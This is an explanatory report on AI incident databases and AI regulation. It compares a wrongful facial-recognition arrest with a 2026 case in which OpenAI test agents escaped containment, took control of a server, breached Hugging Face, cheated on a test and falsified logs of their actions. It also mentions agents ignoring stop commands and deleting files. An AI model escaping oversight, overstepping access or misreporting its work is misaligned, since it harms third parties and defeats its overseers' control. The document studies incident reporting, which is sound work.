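In October 2018, someone stole five watches from a Shinola store in Detroit. Five months later, the Detroit police arranged a facial-recognition search using the store's security video, and the software returned Robert Williams as a possible match. Police arrested Williams, who had nothing to do with the theft, in January 2020 and, according to Michigan Public (2020), held him for about 30 hours.

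In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, using AI agents that were supposed to stay cut off from the internet and from each other. The agents escaped and broke into Hugging Face's systems. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, and that OpenAI admitted five days later that its models had done it.

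The table combines the AIID's own entries with details from court papers, news reports and OpenAI's account.

| Field | Williams's arrest | Hugging Face intrusion |
|---|---|---|
| Record | Incident 74, with 11 reports | Incident 1604, with 12 reports |
| Date | 9 January 2020 | 11 July 2026 |
| Developer | The supplier of the face-search software | OpenAI |
| Deployer | Detroit police, through a state police examiner | OpenAI, in an internal test |
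| Harmed party | Robert Williams | Hugging Face |
| Systems | Facial recognition | GPT-5.6 Sol, an unnamed research model, and the ExploitGym test |
| Harm | Wrongful arrest and detention | Access to internal data and four private code repositories |
| Response | Lawsuit and settlement | Containment, and reports by OpenAI and outside investigators |

The arrest fits the fields well, since it has one victim and a clear date. The police's share of the blame fits less well. In the ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2024), Williams's side argues that the detective relied almost entirely on the match and never checked where Williams had been (he was driving home from work outside Detroit). The police chief at the time called the detective's work "clearly sloppy, sloppy". But the AIID's title is "Detroit Police Wrongfully Arrested Black Man Due To Faulty FRT", which puts the blame on the software.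 The title also leaves the abbreviation for facial-recognition technology unexplained, which Atherton and McGregor now tell editors not to do.

Sometimes the parties disagree about whether AI was involved in an incident at all. OECD's *Faulty AI Facial Recognition Leads to Wrongful Arrest in Detroit* (2025) describes the arrest of LaDonna Crutchfield, who blames facial recognition in a lawsuit, while the police dispute that AI was involved. Editors can describe this disagreement in the record, but anyone counting facial-recognition arrests has to decide whether to include hers.

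The intrusion is hard to record in nearly every field. OpenAI's technical report attributes it mainly to a research prototype that the company never intended to release, and to a lesser extent to GPT-5.6 Sol. Readers can therefore look up GPT-5.6 Sol but not the model most responsible. The variant rule is also hard to apply, because editors can't easily tell whether a later incident involves the same unnamed prototype. "Deployer" is an awkward label for OpenAI, which was testing the models and hadn't put them to use.

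The incident is also hard to date. According to *インシデント 1604*, the AI Incident Database's Japanese copy of the record, the database's editors inferred 11 July from Hugging Face's remark that the intruder had moved through its systems over the previous weekend. OpenAI's report supports that date for the break-in, but the agents had reached the internet by 8 July, and OpenAI's agents had been leaving each other messages since May.

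The OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Testing Environment, Breach Hugging Face and Other Platforms* (2026) counts four affected platforms besides Hugging Face. OpenAI reports that agents used exposed credentials to get into several outside services, but attacked only one besides Hugging Face. The two accounts may differ because they define a breach differently, which a list of names in the "harmed party" field can't show.

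### Who recorded the intrusion

On 26 August 2026, OpenAI published a 37-page report, and METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control AI, published a 91-page one. OpenAI's report covers the earlier warning signs, the break-in and the company's response. In the second report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) concentrate on how the agents behaved. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

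Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning. They took no payment, although they used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, and they couldn't query the research model. They also had to use AI agents for much of the reading, and they describe these agents as often unreliable. In about 7 percent of the transcripts they evaluated, an agent had falsified part of the record of what it did. The falsifications they saw were small, but investigators still can't fully trust the raw records.

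Press accounts can add further errors. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the outside investigators to look only at events from 7 to 13 July. According to Wijk and colleagues, the permitted period began on 26 June, though they concentrated on the later week. An editor relying only on the news story would have entered the wrong dates for the investigation's scope.

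The AIID has no field for recording that agents cooperated to cheat on a test and looked for ways to alter the evidence, which is probably what interests safety researchers most. Editors can mention this in the description, but the 500-character limit leaves little room.

### Evidence for victims and warnings for everyone else

Ethics researchers and campaigners mostly use incident records as evidence that someone has already suffered harm. An AIID record wouldn't prove much in court, but lawyers and journalists can use it to find documents that might. The New York Times' *Facial Recognition Led to Wrongful Arrests. So Detroit Is Making Changes* (2024) reports that Williams sued and won a commitment from the Detroit police as part of the settlement. The AIID keeps that article with the earlier coverage of his arrest, so someone with a similar complaint can read about the harm and the remedy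 in one place.

Safety researchers also want to know about events that did little damage but suggest that worse could follow. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) lists discovering new risks as one use of incident reports, along with checking whether safeguards work and helping insurers estimate risk.

The intrusion had several such warnings. Around 26 May, an OpenAI team noticed an agent using the message board and found instances of forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert, but the on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop. On 4 July, the agents' activity knocked out an internal server, and the next day OpenAI found that somebody or something had taken administrator-level control of it. The company made repairs and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July, but agents were on the internet again a day later. Axios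 headlined its report on these missed signs *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

The public learned of these events only in August, so a database built from the news couldn't have warned anyone before then. Even with earlier publicity, the AIID might have excluded the events in May, because its editors normally leave out failures that stay inside testing. The takeover of the server, which began on 26 June, is more likely to qualify because it damaged OpenAI's own systems. These databases have no reliable way to collect near misses inside AI companies, though forecasters would probably learn more from those than from most of what reaches the press.

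The AIID now collects cases in which deployed agents got out of control. In one record from 2026, an agent reportedly tried to delete the emails of an alignment director at Meta despite her commands to stop. In another, a coding agent reportedly deleted about 48,000 project files during a repair. The current guide has a label for agents that carry out several steps with real authority, such as changing accounts or sending messages.

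These records are useful, but most of them can't show whether an agent deceived anyone. An agent might delete files because it misunderstood an instruction, ignored it, or was trying to hide a mistake, and the harm would look the same. A lie that harms nobody would normally count as an issue at most. To study deception, a researcher would need the agent's full transcript, which a news story seldom includes.

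### What a rising count means

The AIID's incident numbers roughly doubled between January 2025 and autumn 2026, but this doesn't show that AI became more dangerous.

Suppose a database receives 200 reports about chatbots one year and 300 the next, while chatbot use triples. In the second year, the same amount of use led to 100 reports instead of 200, so the rate of reports halved even though the total rose by half.

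Even this figure isn't the rate of harm, because the database never hears about most incidents. If each reported incident produces one report, the number of reports is

*reports = use × incidents per unit of use × share of incidents reported.*

The database supplies only the number of reports. In an invented example, it receives 200 reports in the first year, covering a fifth of that year's incidents, and 300 in the second. How much the number of incidents changed depends on what share of them was reported in the second year.

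| Share reported in the second year | Incidents, first year | Incidents, second year | Change in incidents per use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1,000 | 1,000 | Falls by two-thirds |
| 20% | 1,000 | 1,500 | Halves |
| 10% | 1,000 | 3,000 | None |
| 5% | 1,000 | 6,000 | Doubles |

The amount of reporting could easily change this much. A new law or a famous case might bring in more reports, while journalists might lose interest in chatbots that invent legal citations once such cases become common. Duplicate entries, like the OECD's seven, would distort the figures further.

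It's also hard to choose a unit for measuring AI use. An agent that works all night might count as one user, one task or thousands of separate actions. Aviation has a better measure because airlines know how far they fly people, which allows McGregor to cite an 81-fold fall in deaths per passenger mile since 1970. Atherton and McGregor warn researchers not to use incident counts to compare safety without a comparable measure of exposure.

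The number of incidents can also grow while the rate falls. In the row where incidents per use halve, there are still 500 more incidents than in the first year, and a safer average conversation does not lessen the harm to the victims. A low rate of minor incidents does not rule out a rare catastrophe either.

### What the press and the editors miss

The AI Incident Database's early compilers searched Google and opened promising links from the first three pages of results, according to the database's own history. An event that no newspaper covered had little chance of being recorded. By 2024 the collection had grown to more than 3,300 reports from 1,200 websites, but *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) credits only 96 named submitters.

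Atherton and McGregor expect the collection to overrepresent rich countries, well-known companies, spectacular events and news in English. A benefits office could wrongly reject claims for years in a language no editor reads, and the case might never appear. They advise editors to search local outlets and use non-English search terms when they can. Even the Williams arrest was probably not the first of its kind. "This is just the first time we know about it," the face-recognition researcher Clare Garvie said in a 2020 article that the AI Incident Database preserves.

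Editors also have to make judgment calls. A propaganda campaign with 50 fake videos could be one incident, or several if some of the videos had their own victims and consequences. Atherton and McGregor allow one record for the whole campaign and separate records for important parts of it. This helps someone looking for a particular case, but it makes incident totals less meaningful. By its own account, the AI Incident Database also lacks aviation's clear definitions, and its rules grow over time, so editors might accept an event today that they would have rejected in 2021.

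### Why aviation gets better reports

Aviation has independent investigators and protection for people who report mistakes, both of which AI mostly lacks. Government investigators study serious crashes, including the human errors behind them. The aviation regulator also generally waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the pilot promptly reports it through NASA's confidential reporting system. An AI engineer who reports a near miss to the AIID has no such protection and may be breaking a confidentiality agreement.

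Wijk and colleagues were at OpenAI by invitation. They write that they knew a report could discourage companies from letting outsiders in again, and that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, though they stand by their conclusions. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* wanted the kind of access American transport-safety investigators have, compelled by law if necessary. Another thought the report was limited but much better than the company's own account alone. Both commenters seem right, and some governments have begun to require companies to report certain incidents.

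Confidential reporting wouldn't suit every case. Other developers can learn a lot from a near miss inside an AI company even if they never find out which company it was. But Williams had to know that the police had used facial recognition, and he had to be able to name them in public. CSET's *AI Incident Collection* advises beginning with clear goals, and here the goals call for different systems: a confidential channel for near misses and a public record for people who have already suffered harm.

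### Who reads the records and who acts

Incident databases cover a wider range of harms than most model cards or red-team exercises, because editors can add kinds of harm that nobody anticipated. Volunteers, paid editors and software record the incidents, but they depend on journalists, courts and companies for the facts. The main evidence in the Williams case came from the injured man's side, while nearly all the evidence in the Hugging Face case came from the two companies. Outsiders saw the agents' transcripts in that case only because OpenAI let them.

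McGregor designed the AIID for product managers, risk officers, engineers and researchers. A manager planning a video service for children, for instance, could look up incident 1, in which YouTube Kids recommended inappropriate videos. People harmed by an AI system can use the database too, but they weren't among the users he described, and they may not know that AI was involved.

Adding a record doesn't oblige anyone to act. Editors can attach later responses, such as a recall or a fine, but someone else has to make them happen. OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model on 25 July 2026, 12 days after the intrusion ended, while Williams waited about four years for his settlement.

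## What laws and official standards require

Reporting to the AI Incident Database is voluntary, as were the first model cards and system cards. Some governments now require developers to document and test their systems and report serious failures. The European Union does this mainly through one law, the AI Act. The United States has no comparable federal law, but it has a few state and city laws and some voluntary standards.

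### High-risk systems in the EU

The AI Act classes a system as high-risk mainly based on its use. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives CV-sorting software, exam scoring and credit scoring as examples. Before selling such a system, the developer must write technical documentation and keep it ready for regulators.

Much of the content required by the European Commission's *Annex IV* comes from AI ethics. The developer must supply, "where relevant", datasheets on where the training data came from and how people selected, labelled and cleaned it. The file must give the system's accuracy both overall and for the specific groups it will be used on, which amounts to a disaggregated evaluation. It must also cover potentially discriminatory impacts. The people responsible for a test must date and sign the report, which the original model card didn't require. Annex IV doesn't set a maximum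 accuracy gap between groups, however, and a rejected job applicant won't normally see the file.

To test for racial bias, a developer needs to know people's race, and EU privacy law restricts the use of such data. In July 2026, a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus widened the legal basis for using personal data to detect bias, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

The same package, which came into force on 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk rules six days before most of them were due to start. The National Law Review reports that the rules for stand-alone systems, including hiring tools, now apply from 2 December 2027. Those for AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices, apply from 2 August 2028. So as of December 2026, no developer has to produce an Annex IV file, and compliance can't yet be measured. Once the rules apply, breaking them can bring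 a fine of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

Some organisations will also have to assess how a high-risk system affects people's fundamental rights before they start using it. The duty falls mainly on public bodies, private providers of public services, lenders and some insurers. A city council that bought a hiring tool would need an assessment, but a chain of shoe shops using the same tool generally wouldn't. This assessment is probably the closest thing in the Act to a sociotechnical evaluation. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission has drafted a template for it and is taking comments until 15 January 2027.

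### General-purpose models in the EU

The duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025. Under the European Commission's *Article 53*, every developer must:

- keep technical documentation and give it on request to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models
- give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limits
- have a policy for complying with copyright law
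- publish a summary of the content it used for training

Open-source developers are exempt from the first two requirements unless their model is one of the most advanced, which the Act calls models with systemic risk. They must still provide the summary, and the European Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that they must use the official template for it.

Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025. The European Union's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* (2025) comes with a form for the technical documentation. Under this chapter, developers should normally answer questions from companies building on their models within 14 days. The code only encourages developers to publish the form's contents.

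Developers of models with systemic risk have further duties. The law itself requires them to carry out and document adversarial testing (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk*). The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), gives the details. A developer that signs the code must write a risk management framework, then send the AI Office a Model Report on each model by the time it goes on the market. The evaluations can include red-teaming and uplift studies. The developer must also send the AI Office an updated report on the most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions.

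The Model Report must contain much of what Reed and colleagues found missing from system cards in 2025. The developer must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, explain how testers drew out the model's abilities, and compare the model's scores with human scores where possible. It must also describe the conditions under which the case for releasing the model would no longer hold. But these details go to the AI Office, and the developer must publish a summary only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks.

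The code also normally requires developers to give an adequate number of outside testers free access to their most capable models, including the version with the fewest safeguards. Developers can't retaliate against testers who follow certain rules, and usually can't delay publication for more than 30 business days.

Signatories to the code promise not to release a model whose risks are unacceptable. They decide what counts as acceptable, but must define measurable levels of risk and justify them to the AI Office. The code therefore requires signatories to set their own capability thresholds.

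*Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. X signed only the safety chapter, and Meta did not sign. Both still have to obey the Act, but must show compliance some other way.

### Deadlines for reporting incidents

The EU has two sets of rules on serious incidents. The code covers models with systemic risk, and the European Commission's *Article 73* covers high-risk systems.

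| What happened | Model with systemic risk, under the code | High-risk system, under Article 73 |
|---|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | No separate deadline |
| Someone died | 10 days | 10 days |
| Other serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights | 15 days | 15 days |

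Article 73 also sets a two-day deadline for "widespread infringement". Because the EU has postponed the rules for high-risk systems, this half of the table presumably won't matter much before December 2027. The Commission was due to publish guidance on Article 73 by 2 August 2025 but issued only a draft that September, according to Latham & Watkins.

Under the code, the reporting period starts when the developer learns that its model was involved in an incident. A company that monitors its agents poorly will learn this later, so its deadline will also be later, which could matter in a case like the Hugging Face intrusion. The code covers development before release, but a research prototype that never reaches the market is less clearly covered.

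The first report must cover the dates, the harm, the victims and the chain of events. The developer must then update it every four weeks and send a final report, with an analysis of the cause, within 60 days of resolving the incident. These reports contain far more detail than the AI Incident Database can get from a newspaper. But they go to regulators, so other developers may learn nothing from them. The code states that reporting isn't an admission of wrongdoing, which is weaker protection than the waived penalties that American pilots get.

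Discrimination can count as a breach of fundamental rights under both sets of rules. Article 73 then requires the regulator to tell the public bodies that protect those rights. This could help a wrongly rejected applicant, but only if someone notices the pattern of discrimination.

### The first months of EU enforcement

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their developers up to 3 percent of turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff shortly before that date (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

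The AI Office sent its first formal questions later that month. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August, but Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August. Mätzler is probably right, since he represents model developers and saw the process first-hand.

One set of questions went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published a training-data summary and hadn't taken part in informal talks with the AI Office. This is good evidence that many developers ignored a clear legal duty for a year. It can't be used to calculate a compliance rate, because Mondaq doesn't report how many companies the duty covers. It also can't be used to judge the quality of the summaries that other companies published.

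Some of the most advanced developers were also asked about security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about their safety incidents, including how many there had been and where the EU was affected. An open letter that Uuk describes complained that the strictest duties rely on developers' own reports, and urged the EU to build the capacity to verify them. With 36 people, it will have to choose carefully what to check.

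### From voluntary commitments to state laws in America

In July 2023, seven American AI companies promised the White House that they would have insiders and outsiders test their models before release and would publish reports on the models. The promises covered bias as well as biological and cyber risks, but set no specific penalty for breaking them. That October, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required developers to report red-team results for models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It also told the Labor Department to publish guidance on discrimination in hiring with AI. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

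The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the president on technology policy, asked the public how to make AI developers accountable. NTIA's *AI System Disclosures* (2024), which imposes no duties, groups datasheets, model cards and system cards together and finds them too uneven to compare. For example, Meta's card for its LLaMA model listed training data by source, including 67 percent from a collection called CCNet, while the card for Llama 2 mentioned only a new mix of publicly available data. A reader can't tell whether a gap like this reflects a decision by executives or something about the model. Many respondents wanted common standards, and researchers from Berkeley complained that long cards were "not serving the needs of users or affected people and communities".

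NIST published its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. It organises risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. A 2024 supplement on generative AI lists 12 risks, including help with chemical and biological weapons, harmful bias, and damage to the environment. A company that followed the supplement would have to consider the concerns of both AI ethics and AI safety, but nobody checks whether companies do.

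States have since passed binding laws for frontier developers. California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, applies to models above the same 10²⁶ threshold, and its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These larger developers must publish a safety framework and, with each new frontier model, a report on its intended uses, their assessment of catastrophic risk and the role of outside evaluators. The law expressly allows them to put this information in a model card or system card. Developers must report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency office within 15 days, or alert an authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

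New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives large developers 72 hours to report a safety incident and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. EU fines can be much larger, since a fine of 3 percent of turnover would be €300 million for a company with a turnover of €10 billion.

### New York City's bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144 comes from the fairness tradition and has applied to hiring tools since July 2023. An employer can't use an automated tool that substantially replaces human judgement unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates about the tool at least ten business days before using it. The penalty is up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for each later one.

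The auditor calculates an impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by that of the most selected group. If a tool picks 40 percent of white men, the most selected group, and 24 percent of Black women, the ratio for Black women is 0.6. The audit must cover sex, race and combinations of the two, much as Mitchell and colleagues wanted for model cards. It doesn't have to cover age or disability. The law doesn't set a minimum ratio, but an employer whose tool has a low one may be breaking older discrimination laws.

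Compliance looks poor. For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers did not necessarily break the law, because each employer decides for itself whether its tool replaces enough human judgement to be covered, and can publish nothing if it decides the tool does not. In December 2025 the state comptroller reported that the city's enforcement agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible violations at the same companies.

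### A hiring tool and a frontier model compared

Suppose one company sells a CV-sorting tool to employers in the EU and New York City, and another releases a frontier model in the EU and California. The second company has signed the EU's code.

| | Hiring tool | Frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| Main EU document | Technical file, with datasheets where relevant | Documentation form, risk framework and Model Report |
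| Tests | Accuracy, robustness and possible discrimination | Capabilities and systemic risks, with adversarial testing |
| Results by group | Required | Not specifically required in the Model Report |
| What the public sees | A summary of the bias audit, published by the employer in New York | Training-data summary, and a safety framework and report in California |
| Incident reports go to | National regulators | The AI Office, national regulators where applicable, and California's emergency office |
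| Status in December 2026 | EU duties start in December 2027; New York's apply now | All apply now |

The frontier developer has to produce more, and much sooner. If the hiring tool runs on the frontier model, the tool's maker can ask the frontier developer about the model's limits and should get an answer within 14 days. But the frontier developer may never have measured how the model treats applicants of different races. The tool's maker would then have to measure this itself, though it is probably smaller and knows much less about the training data.

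### One law with separate chapters

The AI Act covers both communities' concerns but mostly keeps them apart. Chapter III covers high-risk systems and Chapter V covers general-purpose models, with different documents and usually different regulators. However, Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) lists threats to fundamental rights alongside weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control among the large-scale harms that developers of advanced models must address. The AI Office also supervises systems that a developer builds on its own model, so if a frontier developer sold a hiring tool built this way, the AI Office would oversee both the tool and the model.

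Some separation between the hiring and frontier rules is reasonable, because whether a hiring tool discriminates depends heavily on the job and the applicants, while a model that can design a pathogen is dangerous whoever builds a product on it. The timing is harder to defend, since the Commission could enforce the frontier rules 16 months before the hiring rules apply. But the EU's bans on practices such as social scoring and emotion recognition at work took effect in February 2025, before any of the duties on general-purpose models, and an ethics researcher might well value a ban more than a paperwork requirement.

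American law separates AI ethics from AI safety more completely. SB 53 and the RAISE Act deal with catastrophic risk and don't require testing for bias, while Local Law 144 deals only with bias. The White House commitments, Biden's order and NIST's framework each covered both, but the commitments and the framework were voluntary, and the order lasted less than 15 months.

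## Why the practices spread while joint research agendas did not

A single system card can now cover both stereotypes and biological weapons, and one EU law regulates both discrimination and loss of control. But AI ethics and AI safety researchers still seldom write papers together. Two large studies of their papers show how separate the two groups are, but neither explains why both groups adopted so many of the same methods.

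### Who writes papers with whom

Roytburg and Miller took the 4,564 authors who had written at least two of the 6,442 papers in their collection, and linked any two who had written a paper together. They report that 83.1 percent of these links join two safety authors or two ethics authors. If authors had chosen their co-authors at random, the figure would have been about 50 percent.

The 83.1 percent figure probably doesn't cover everyone in the network, because Roytburg and Miller classed 51 percent of the authors as mixed. They also report that 73.5 percent of safety authors' links are to other safety authors, and 68.2 percent of ethics authors' links are to other ethics authors. These two percentages are exactly consistent with the 83.1 percent if every link counted has a safety or ethics author at each end. Roytburg and Miller therefore seem to have either left out the mixed authors or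 assigned each of them to one side. If they left them out, the 83.1 percent describes only the authors who had stayed in one field, who make up less than half of the total.

According to the paper's abstract, 5 percent of papers account for more than 85 percent of the connections between the communities, but the detailed results are about authors. The best-connected 5 percent of authors lie on 88.1 percent of the shortest paths from a safety author to an ethics author. When Roytburg and Miller shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was almost as high, at 86.4 percent. A few prolific authors connect the whole network, so this concentration has little to do with the split between safety and ethics.

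Roytburg and Miller also counted how many pairs of authors they could connect in five steps or fewer, where each step goes from an author to a co-author. They could connect 16.9 percent of the pairs with one safety author and one ethics author, compared with 21.5 percent when they assigned the labels at random, which is some evidence of a gap. But they could connect only 15 percent of pairs of ethics authors, compared with 23.6 percent of pairs of safety authors. So an ethics researcher is slightly more likely to be within five steps of a safety researcher than of another ethics researcher. Part of the distance between the communities may be due to ethics researchers being only loosely connected to one another.

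The study also leaves out preprints, where a lot of safety work first appears. It doesn't compare safety and ethics with other pairs of fields, so it can't show whether they are unusually separate. Specialists in most subjects probably co-author mainly with others in their field.

Most importantly, co-authorship doesn't measure who uses a practice. Two people can run red-team exercises the same way without ever meeting. Roytburg and Miller acknowledge that their method measures social and institutional separation and could miss a good deal of influence. They also used "red teaming" as a keyword for safety, so a paper about red-teaming a chatbot for racist remarks would count as at least partly a safety paper. Their numbers therefore can't show whether ethics researchers have taken up red-teaming.

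### What the papers are about

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh looked at the content of papers instead. They listed the risks and remedies that each field studies, then gave each of about 3,550 papers up to three labels from these lists. They found that researchers in both fields study red-teaming and worry about the quality of benchmarks. Ethics researchers mostly want benchmarks that reveal unfair outcomes, while safety researchers want ones that reveal weak robustness, misuse and uncontrollable abilities. The biggest difference in method is that ethics researchers often involve the people a system affects, while safety researchers almost never do.

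The table shows how often they used some of their labels for remedies in AI ethics.

| Remedy | Times used |
|---|---|
| Fair design led by participants or affected communities | 290 |
| Documentation and standardisation requirements | 167 |
| Internal and external audits | 153 |
| Frameworks for curating and documenting data | 82 |
| Systems for reporting harmful events | 16 |
| Red-teaming | 14 |
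| Bias bounties | 4 |

These counts make red-teaming look like a rather minor subject in AI ethics, even though every large developer does it. Ethics researchers write a lot about documentation, but the list of safety remedies has no label for it. The nearest label is probably "model provenance and audit trails", which Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh used 39 times.

One of the two researchers assigned all the labels from titles and abstracts alone. They would have missed a paper that mentioned a red-team exercise only in its methods section, so the true number is probably higher than 14. They saw the papers in random order, which reduces order bias, but nobody independently checked the labels.

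Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also used software to compare the wording of the abstracts and found that the two fields have become more alike, mainly because safety papers have moved closer to ethics papers. They warn that AI writing tools may be part of the reason, since they make everyone's prose more similar. If the convergence is real, the overlap in subjects is growing faster than the overlap in authors.

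### Ten mechanisms and no ranking of harms

People can agree on methods without agreeing on which harms matter most. Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020), in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, did so in a report with 59 authors from companies such as OpenAI, Google and Intel, and from universities and non-profits. The report grew out of a workshop in April 2019 and recommends ten mechanisms:

- for institutions: third-party auditing, red-teaming, bias and safety bounties, and sharing information about incidents
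- for software: audit trails, research on interpretability (how a model reaches its outputs), and machine learning that protects privacy
- for hardware: secure chips, precise measurement of computing power, and computing power for academics

The mechanisms all aim to help people check what AI developers claim. Brundage and colleagues call a claim verifiable if someone could find evidence that makes it more or less likely to be true. The claim could be that a translation service keeps documents private, or that a self-driving car is safe. Brundage and colleagues say they don't know which claims are the most important to check. They also mention that some people treat harmful bias as part of safety, and add in a footnote that "little hinges on this terminological issue".

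Someone designing a bounty doesn't need to decide whether bias counts as a safety problem. The organiser has to set the prizes, choose the judges and promise to publish the results whether the entrants are looking for bias or for unsafe behaviour. But a funder who had set aside money for "safety" would have to decide that question before approving an application to study biased hiring software.

The report is weaker evidence of agreement than its list of 59 authors suggests. Apart from the five main authors, they didn't necessarily endorse all of it. The red-teaming section covers only safety and security because those were its writers' areas of expertise. Several authors came from institutes concerned with long-term risk, such as Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, so the two communities weren't equally represented.

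All four of the mechanisms for institutions are now in use to some extent. This is not all due to Brundage and colleagues, because some companies already had red teams and the Partnership on AI was already building its incident database. Bounties are the clearest example of a method spreading while each company chose which harm to target. Brundage and colleagues proposed them for bias and safety together, but Twitter's bounty was for bias, and the later ones from Anthropic and OpenAI were for catastrophic misuse.

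### Forms that leave the harm open

One explanation is that the practices are boundary objects, a concept Susan Leigh Star and James Griesemer introduced in 1989. In *Contesting AI Safety*, Wang (2024) describes a boundary object as something that gives different communities a loose common understanding without their agreeing on a precise definition.

Wang's example is the word "safety". In the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, safety included protection from discrimination and bias. SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, was mainly about AI models that could cause mass casualties or enormous financial damage. A politician can promise "AI safety" to people who want quite different things, even though, as Wang points out, a model could meet either standard and fail the other.

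A red-team exercise can work in a similar way. It has testers, attempts, scores and a report, but the method doesn't define what counts as a failure. One team can look for slurs and another for nerve agents, and each will understand the other's report. Winecoff and Bogen (2024), who work at the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil-rights group, make a similar point about documents inside a company in *Improving Governance Outcomes Through AI Documentation*. Developers, compliance staff and user researchers may all use the same document for different purposes, and it can still help them work together.

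If this explanation is right, the parts of a practice that name a particular harm should spread less than the rest. Model cards fit this prediction fairly well, since frontier developers kept the general parts of the template and mostly dropped the separate results for different groups of people.

This explanation is too easy to apply after the fact. People can describe almost any successful form as a boundary object, and neither Wang nor Winecoff and Bogen compare forms that spread with forms that didn't. A form open enough to be of some use to everyone may also not serve anyone very well. According to Winecoff and Bogen, a standard format makes systems easier to compare but may leave out what matters most about a particular system.

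### Methods from outside both fields

Another possibility is that the practices spread because either community could adopt them without accepting that the other was right. Red-teaming came from the military and computer security, and incident databases came from aviation, rather than from AI ethics or AI safety. Brundage and colleagues also drew most of their institutional proposals from outside AI. They took bounties from computer security and cited finance and air travel as models for auditing.

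This probably helped, but it doesn't explain why some practices spread more than others. All six, including datasheets, derive from practices outside AI, yet datasheets spread less than model cards. Companies were also willing to borrow from AI ethics. OpenAI, for example, adopted model cards within a year of their invention.

The practical advantages of borrowing may matter more than the diplomatic ones. When Brundage and colleagues wrote their report, few AI developers were expert at working out how someone might attack a system. But computer-security firms had been doing this for years, so a developer that wanted a red team could hire experienced people. There was no comparable profession for testing a chatbot's effect on society.

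### Companies as the meeting place

Researchers can choose which harms to study, but a company that releases a chatbot has to deal with all of them. The same chatbot may insult a customer and help a hacker. Employees who disagree about which is worse can still test for both and put the results in the same system card, without writing a paper together or attending the same conference.

This explains why red-teaming can be universal among large developers but rare in the ethics literature. It also fits developers' preference for model cards over datasheets, since good test results help sell a product and a frank account of its training data doesn't.

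But a company that employs both kinds of people won't necessarily do the work. Winecoff and Bogen reviewed 37 proposals for documenting AI and 21 studies of what happens when people try it. They found that companies usually don't reward documentation unless a regulation or a client requires it. The people who write the documents often don't benefit from them, and they expect to be promoted for building products instead. Many of them care more about following company policy than about ethics, so they may overlook a problem that the policy doesn't mention.

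Companies took up documentation without proof that it works. Only eight of the 37 proposals came with any empirical evidence to guide their design, use or evaluation. Most of the others were tried out only by their inventors, who were presumably more enthusiastic about the format than the average engineer would be.

This explanation doesn't fit incident databases, because they developed outside the companies. So companies were the main place where AI ethics and AI safety met over cards and red-teaming, but not over every practice.

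### Pressure from governments, customers and the public

If companies document their systems mainly when forced to, outside pressure may explain why the practices spread. The dates suggest that this pressure didn't come from the law at first. OpenAI published a model card for GPT-2 years before the White House obtained any commitments from developers, and large developers continued red-teaming after the federal duty to report the results ended. Governments seem mostly to have required practices that already existed.

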